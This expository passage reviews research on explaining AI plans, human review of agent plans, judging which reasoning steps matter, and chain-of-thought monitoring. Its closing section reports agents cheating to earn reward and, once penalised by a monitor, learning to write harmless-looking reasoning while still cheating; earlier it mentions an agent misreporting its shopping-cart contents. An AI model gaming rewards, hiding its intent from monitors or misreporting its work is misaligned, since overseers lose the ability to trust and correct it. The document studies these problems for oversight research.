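People may read a plan or a rationale to predict what a system will do, decide whether to let it go ahead, find the cause of a failure, or learn why it chose one action over another. An executable plan is better for prediction because the executor will attempt the listed steps. Agents that only announced their plans followed fewer than half of them on three of the four task sets that Oota and colleagues used.

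Even an exact plan can be hard to follow when it is long. Fox and colleagues mention a plan for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The benefit comes only in the evening, when demand peaks and the network no longer has the flexibility to make the change. Someone reading the plan in order would see no reason for the afternoon step. A program can find the connection by tracing which facts each action supplies to later ones, as STRIPS did in its triangle tables. But the longest plan in Laule and colleagues' tests had 557 steps, and few people would check every connection in a plan that long.

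### Why this action and not another?

People who ask why a plan contains an action usually have a different action in mind. Fox and colleagues point out that it doesn't help them to hear that the action led closer to the goal, an answer a planner could truthfully give for any action. A contrastive question names both actions, as in "Why A rather than B?" Fox and colleagues propose answering it by making the planner replan with B and comparing the two plans.

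In their example, two rovers have to sample rock in one place and soil in another, photograph an object, and transmit the results. In the planner's solution, Rover 0 samples the rock and transmits the result, Rover 1 does the rest, and the mission takes 53 units of time. A user might ask why Rover 1 did not sample the rock. To answer this, Fox and colleagues removed Rover 0's sampling action from the list of possible actions and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 units, so the answer is that having Rover 1 sample the rock would take 10 units longer.

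Rover 1 did everything in the new plan, so a user might ask why Rover 0 did nothing. When Fox and colleagues required at least one action from Rover 0, the planner had it drive to the rock and do nothing there. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the planner found no plan, because Rover 0 had no route to the soil and did not carry the right camera. A user could learn from replanning that Rover 0 had no other useful job, but would have to read the problem definition to find out why.

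The result also depends on how the planner takes up the user's suggestion, as Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) show in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*. In their example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places, and the plan takes 62 units of time. The user would like to keep one truck in reserve, and therefore changes "load package 1 into truck 2" to "load package 1 into truck 1". Borgo and colleagues tried four ways of replanning:

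- The planner starts again from the beginning and has to include the new action somewhere. It swaps the packages and still uses both trucks.
- The planner also has to perform the action within a set period. The result is the same.
- The planner keeps the old plan up to the changed action and replans only what follows. It uses one truck and takes 104 units. In a version where one driver starts far away, that driver still walks to the trucks, although the other could have made both deliveries, and the plan takes 186 units.
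- The planner replans the parts before and after the action separately. In the version with the distant driver, it uses one truck and the nearby driver, and takes 104 units.

The first two plans satisfy the request as the user entered it but don't answer the user's intended question, which was about using one truck. The fourth method can also fail to answer the intended question, for example if the user changes the first loading action instead of the second.

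Such a comparison shows only that the planner found no better plan that includes the user's action. Borgo and colleagues note that planners often miss the best plan in problems that involve times and quantities, so the user's suggestion may be an improvement. Still, anyone can rerun the comparison and check the plans' costs, whereas a language model's written answer to the same question may not be based on any comparison.

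### Correcting the reader's map

People can also reject a good plan because their information differs from the planner's. For example, if a robot takes a detour because rubble blocks a corridor, a supervisor whose map shows the corridor as open will think the route is a mistake. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, distinguish this from the case where a person has the right information but cannot reason through as many possibilities as the planner.

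Model reconciliation explains the plan by correcting the supervisor's model of the task. Let $M$ be that model, $E$ a set of corrections, and $C_{M+E}(\pi)$ the cost of plan $\pi$ in the corrected model. The corrections are a complete explanation of the robot's plan $\pi$ if no other plan is cheaper once the supervisor accepts them:

$$C_{M+E}(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} C_{M+E}(\pi').$$

A minimal explanation contains as few corrections as possible. The supervisor needs to be told about the rubble in the corridor, but not about rubble in parts of the building that no sensible route would cross.

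Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied how people explain plans in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first study, 22 participants played a search-and-rescue robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Most marked every difference between the robot's map and the teammate's. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most gave a minimal explanation.

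In the second study, 27 participants played the supervisor. They saw a route on a possibly outdated map and earned points for judging correctly whether it was the best route or only a workable one. They could give up a few points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map. Those who asked for one usually judged the route correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map.

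These results provide little evidence about whether people would catch a bad plan. The researchers threatened a large penalty for accepting an impossible route, but the game contained no impossible routes. They also knew exactly what map each participant had, whereas a real robot would have to guess what its supervisor believes. The corrections always come from the robot's model, so if the robot wrongly believes that rubble blocks the corridor, its explanation will persuade the supervisor to accept an unnecessary detour.

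A robot can avoid having to explain its route by choosing the one that looks best on the supervisor's map. In this experiment, such routes had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A plan that is correct for a wrong model will still fail, but a formal plan can help locate the fault. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission. Its software keeps a list of the facts the plan relies on and compares it with new observations. At time 215 the vehicle detected that there was no passage between two waypoints it was due to travel between at time 401, so the software could report which fact had changed and which later step would fail. It could not have done this for a hazard missing from the model.

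A chain of thought can contain a visible mistake, such as an arithmetic error, that helps the reader begin looking for the cause of a failure. It can also mislead the reader about the cause. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign, while the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". An engineer who believed this would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

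### Reviewing an agent's plan before it runs

Many agents now show the user a plan in ordinary language and wait for approval. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well this works, using 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. One group only watched, one could edit the plans, one could correct the actions during execution, and one could do both.

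In their study, He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table's trust figures come from the group that only watched, and its last four columns give the share of correct results in each group.

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Only watched | Edited plans | Corrected actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
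| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

People trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the good ones. The clearest example is the currency plan, which put both exchanges into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 89% of the people who only watched trusted the plan, and few of the people who could edit the plan fixed it.

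He et al. count trust as calibrated when a person trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan with any other rating. By this measure, participants' trust was calibrated about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. The measure is too strict for the credit card plan, which was rated 3 but was reasonable to trust because it worked 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

Editing improved the currency plan slightly but made good plans worse. For the alarms, the rate of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Editing also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence in the plans.

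In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but during execution the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could have learned this from reading the plan. When people could correct the assistant's actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, so most of them still missed the mistake. Across all the tasks, about a third of the plans with the top rating led to a wrong result, nearly always because the model filled in an action's details wrongly or produced no valid action. An executor that runs a formal plan does not have to translate each step into an action like this. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but people would be no better at noticing the remaining ones.

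### Getting reviewers to look harder

Asking reviewers a question about the plan can help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. They planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Before their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

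The question about assumptions reduced reliance on faulty output the most, without making the task more demanding. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, even though it reduced this reliance less. They could also read the draft, which contained the same error as the plan, so the experiment does not show how many errors they would have found from the plan alone.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company worked with the agent and could edit its plans or take over the browser. They still got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices. One participant believed the agent's report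 that it had put three items in the shopping cart, when there were only two.

Twelve people then tried three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last study, an interface based on these findings helped another 12 people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because so few people took part.

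In a larger study of programming, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without producing an error message. They too often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks. *Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence that people do not reliably prefer the plans that help them complete a task, which fits Oota and colleagues' finding that a plan's rating barely predicted success.

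### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Many researchers use a language model as a judge of another model's reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether such judges can tell from the text which steps influenced the answer. They measured a step's importance by its advantage:

$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step}).$$

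To estimate the two probabilities, they had the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but only the second had an effect. It led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

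Only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were important, meaning that they clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The best judge without special training did better than chance, but its score was only about one-ninth of the highest possible given the measurement noise.

Training judges on measured examples helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of steps that the better judges ranked as most important. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps really were important, close to the limit set by noise. In solutions with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were, against a limit of 72%. Part of the difference may be because wrong solutions often went wrong in the step that stated the answer, which is easy to spot.

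The judges may have been better at identifying logically necessary steps, which is a different task. Du and colleagues' measure depends on what else the model might have written, which no reader can see. A judge gets no credit for picking a logically necessary step if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent, because the step then has no advantage. The study also tested models as readers, not people.

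Judges can also overlook missing steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from the middle of chains of thought and had three models rate how complete the shortened chains were. All three gave higher ratings than the reference ratings, which came from another run of one of the models, GPT-4.1, with the deleted steps visible.

### How much research depends on reading the reasoning

Barez and colleagues surveyed how often researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of how a model works. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. A program extracted the relevant passages, and GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the chain of thought for safety.

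GPT-4o placed 21.7% of the papers in the top two levels, where a central claim would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. The claim was about the method in 18.6% of all papers, for example when researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and about safety or fitness for use in the other 3.1%. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but did not rely on it for anything else.

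The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13, or 23%, which is nearly the same as the overall figure, but 13 papers are too few to conclude much about the field.

The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with GPT-4o about 10 papers it had placed in the top two levels. If the sample resembled the whole collection, GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so nearly half of those 22 may not belong there. Most of the 10 used chains of thought in their methods, for instance as a reward signal in training, but made no explicit claim about interpretability. The check does not show how many papers GPT-4o missed.

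### What a rationale can add

A rationale can include information that a formal plan has no place for, such as the purpose of a step and the system's assumptions and uncertainties. In the earlier database example, a bare list of actions would include the copying step but not its purpose, which the person needs to know to see why the agent shouldn't skip it.

Readers can check many such statements without knowing whether they influenced the system. If an agent writes that it assumes the museum is open on Monday, the user can look up the opening hours. This may be why, in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, stated assumptions helped people find errors. A reader can also find a gap in a mathematical argument, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in the Putnam solutions, and reject the argument regardless of how the network reached its answer.

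A reader can also detect misconduct from an incomplete rationale. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring as long as it contains some information about a harmful intention. They cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which chains of thought revealed that agents were cheating to earn reward in training.

A suspicious statement is a good reason to stop an agent and investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent's next action is safe. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the models learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat.
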